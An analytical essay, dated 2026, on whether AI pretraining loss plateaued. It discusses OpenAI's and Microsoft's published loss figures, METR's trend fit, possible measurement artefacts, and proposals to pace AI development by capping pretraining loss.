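The claim took hold after The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that some OpenAI employees saw a much smaller improvement from GPT-4 to a new model, called Orion, than from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI released Orion, then its largest model, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The company's models that reasoned in writing were already better at mathematics than GPT-4.5.

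Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, dividing recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now back in the age of research, "just with big computers". Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance had become unreliable, because small models now often beat much larger ones.

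In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, published in March 2026, Marcus counted Meta and xAI as two more failures of scaling, and called them two of the most expensive scientific experiments in history. He wrote that Meta's latest model was good but not great, and that Elon Musk had conceded that his company xAI was not built right the first time and was being rebuilt.

None of this shows that the loss had stopped falling. Sutskever was talking about where the next gains would come from, and he could be right even if larger models still predicted text better. Hooker compares models trained with old and new methods. A small model from 2025 may beat a large one from 2022 because its developers had better training text and methods, and a large model trained the same way might beat both. Marcus has the weakest evidence, because Musk was talking about how he had built a company,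 and we can learn little from a badly run project about what a well-run one of the same size would achieve.

The optimists offered little more evidence. Microsoft AI said in its June keynote speech, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), that "the scaling laws are holding" and predicted a thousandfold increase in the compute applied to leading models within a few years. The company has an obvious interest in believing that the scaling laws are holding, because it is planning to buy that much hardware.

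### The losses that OpenAI and Microsoft published

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI held out of training. Microsoft then published a figure for its model MAI-2 Base. TheZvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that his team had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text and that the two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable.

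| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects the next new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

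The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each actual next token. This mean has risen by about ten percentage points since GPT-3.5.

The loss fell unevenly between these points. TheZvi reads the chart as showing that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, predicts the code hardly any better than GPT-4 did, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Suleyman puts the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model close to Microsoft's 0.819. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is far below GPT-5.2's, and that of an unreleased internal model is lower again.

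GPT-4.5 was an exception to the flat stretch. TheZvi puts it about level with GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, and attributes this to its size. If that is right, GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the base models OpenAI released for the rest of 2025, even though it started the talk of a wall. People had judged it as a product, comparing it with models that had extensive training in reasoning.

GPT-6.2 Astra was also a disappointing release. A rival model, Fable 5.2, still led Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark index when run at its most expensive setting. TheZvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative because the model often misjudges what the user wants, even though it solves extremely hard problems. A disappointing release is therefore poor evidence that pretraining has stalled.

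METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measured the change of pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models, leaving out the internal model, and let the fit choose the date where the lines meet. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

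The ratio depends on where the series starts. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, as much as the slower first line falls in more than three and a half years. Starting the fit at GPT-4 would probably make the first line flatter and the ratio larger. The second line covers less than a year, which is a weak basis for a forecast. If loss kept falling at the second line's rate from 0.76, OpenAI's models would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range within five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

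### What held the loss up, and what brought it down

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so a flat stretch may mean only that OpenAI wasn't making its base models much larger. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the chart as confirmation of his view that pretraining never stalled and had only become boring while attention went to reinforcement learning. But he also asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flat stretch was due to a pause in scaling.

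gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks most of it was. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), people in the field commonly understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model known inside the company as Spud followed around March 2026, which fits the date of the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements, and then used its existing extra computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough for a large run of three to four months.

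gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and faults METR for leaving it out. The main alternative is that AI systems are now speeding up the research themselves, which would make the faster decline more likely to continue. OpenAI's own account is closer to gw's. It attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and only in smaller part to automation, though it says that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

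If gw is right, the loss stayed flat for a time because OpenAI had trouble making training work at a larger size, not because of saturation. That explanation is also consistent with Sutskever's remark, since both research and bigger computers brought the loss down, and OpenAI hasn't published how much each contributed.

Knowing the compute would not be enough to separate them, because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. If a developer divides compute between parameters and text in the best way, the scaling law makes the reducible part of the loss shrink as

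L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give an exponent of about −0.178. Those constants are for web text, so the table below is only an illustration. It shows how much more compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 by scale alone, for three guesses at the irreducible loss.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Still reducible at 0.91 | Still reducible at 0.76 | Increase in compute |
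|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 125 times |

Suppose OpenAI disclosed that it had used 13 times as much compute as for GPT-4. Scale would explain the whole improvement if the irreducible loss is 0.50, but if it is 0.65, better methods would have had to contribute as much as another tenfold increase in compute. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, so he presumably thinks the irreducible loss is lower than that, but all three rows remain possible.

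Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports the company's figures for MAI-Base-2, apparently the model behind Microsoft's score. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. Microsoft trained it on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days, or about 14.6 million chip-hours. That gives one point on the chart Raschka wants. A second Microsoft model, trained by the same method with a different amount of compute and scored on the same code, would begin to show a slope.

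### Could the bend come from the measurement?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. TheZvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The measurement could have distorted the curve in three ways, not all in the same direction.

A change of tokenizer could be hiding some real progress in the flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and from GPT-4o on OpenAI used o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. TheZvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose o200k needs 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, and would have to improve by 0.05 to match GPT-4's score. But the change can't explain the drop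 in 2026, unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer that splits code into smaller pieces.

Suleyman suggests that laboratories report bits per byte, which, like bits per character, doesn't depend on the tokenizer. If a token covered four bytes of code on average, Microsoft's 0.819 would be about 0.3 bits per byte. That is less than half of Gwern's estimate for people reading English. But code is far more repetitive than prose, so the lower figure doesn't mean the model predicts better than a person.

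The size of the test set is another worry. TheZvi reports that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. This matters less for the shape of the curve than for the individual values, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually hard file raises every model's loss, so it has little effect on the differences between models.

The most serious worry is that the test text is all code from one company. OpenAI warns that the code scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are a poor proxy for their general abilities, given their training data. A milder version of the problem could affect newer models. If OpenAI put more code into its training mix in 2026, or code more like its own, the loss on this test would drop faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka cites the share of code in the mix as the sort of unglamorous choice that still brings gains, and better training text helped Patel and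 Han's small models more than better designs did. OpenAI says it chose this test because it's the one it relies on most. It also says that older and newer models should be compared on general text, but it hasn't published that comparison.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss also falls over time, which makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's improvement comes entirely from a quirk of its code. The curve doesn't show whether OpenAI's bend of February 2026 is real, because that bend could come from OpenAI's own schedule of training runs and need not appear at other laboratories.

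### Whether abilities appear at particular losses

Pachocki published the figures because he wants developers to agree on limits based on loss. He argues that new abilities have appeared as the loss reached certain values, and that nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which value. GPT-3.5, at a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could use written reasoning productively. Abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that he calls transformative appeared below 0.8.

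Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began answering them one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research, perhaps as soon as 2027.

He is probably right that nobody foresaw where each ability would appear, but this also weakens his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He is left expecting something important to happen again only because it has happened a few times before.

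It's harder to show that the loss was responsible. TheZvi points out that everything about these models has been improving at once, so almost any two measures of progress will rise together. A new base model usually comes with new reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't published a test that changed only one of them. An open problem is also an extreme case of all-or-nothing marking, so a moderate improvement in each step of a proof could produce the same large increase in answers.

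The flat stretch is the best evidence against tying ability closely to loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 the loss hardly moved, yet OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and became much better at mathematics and programming. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread still active in 2026, describes this improvement using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models caused that acceleration, and Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025.

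OpenAI's models therefore began improving faster in the middle of the period when their loss was flat. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's line on the index has only that one bend, so the sevenfold change in the loss in 2026 hasn't yet produced another. The index is noisy and the new models are recent, so a second bend may still appear. Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, and that GPT-4's loss was already low enough to support the reasoning models that followed. That may be true, but then reaching a given loss only makes an ability possible, and the ability itself may appear years later.

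Du's experiments give his view some support. In small models with the same design, trained on the same text, scores on several tests began to rise at one particular loss. Microsoft's model now allows a similar test at full scale, because its loss is close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, which a different company trained. If both models received the same further training and then succeeded and failed at the same tasks, the loss would look like a good summary of what a base model can do. If only one of them could find serious software flaws, the loss would be missing something important. PYMNTS reports a related objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

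### How to read the next flat stretch

Within a year of the end of 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by more than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Before that, it had been nearly level for almost three years, even though OpenAI had more money and researchers than almost any other company. Anyone who had seen the company's loss chart then would have had good reason to think that pretraining had saturated.

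GPT-4.5 is evidence against that conclusion. It was larger than the neighbouring models on the chart and, as far as TheZvi can tell, had a lower loss. When one larger model has a lower loss, that is strong evidence that the curve is flat because the other models weren't scaled up, even if all of them are level. A poor loss would have been less informative, because the model might have reached a limit or might just have been trained badly.

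The next plateau in pretraining loss may be harder to interpret if developers adopt Pachocki's limits. A laboratory that keeps to a limit will deliberately stop its loss from falling, and one that wants to evade the limit has a reason to make its loss look worse than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite on any text that includes the letter.

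An auditor would catch that trick at once, but other cases are less clear. A company might have honest reasons to change its tokenizer, or to train a model to predict several tokens at a time or fill in hidden ones, and any of these could raise its measured loss. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limits, with auditors to check for evasion. They also think existing base models may be good enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, a flat pretraining loss, whether real or contrived, would be a poor guide to how fast AI was advancing.

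Companies could easily publish some of the missing figures. TheZvi argues that each company's loss figures over time would be useful even before anyone can compare companies, because the trend within one family of models matters most. Google's figures for 2023 to 2025 would be especially informative. If Google's loss fell steadily while OpenAI's stayed flat, the pause was specific to OpenAI. If both stayed flat while both companies increased their compute, Sutskever and Hooker would have a much stronger case.

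Meta and xAI could similarly show at what stage the models in Marcus's two examples fell short, by publishing the pretraining loss they predicted for each model beside the loss it reached. Developers routinely predict the loss of a large run from smaller ones, and Kaplan notes that laboratories can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the loss matched the prediction, the trouble began after pretraining. If it was higher, either the run contained a mistake or the scaling law had begun to fail, and repeating the run with the mistake corrected would show which.
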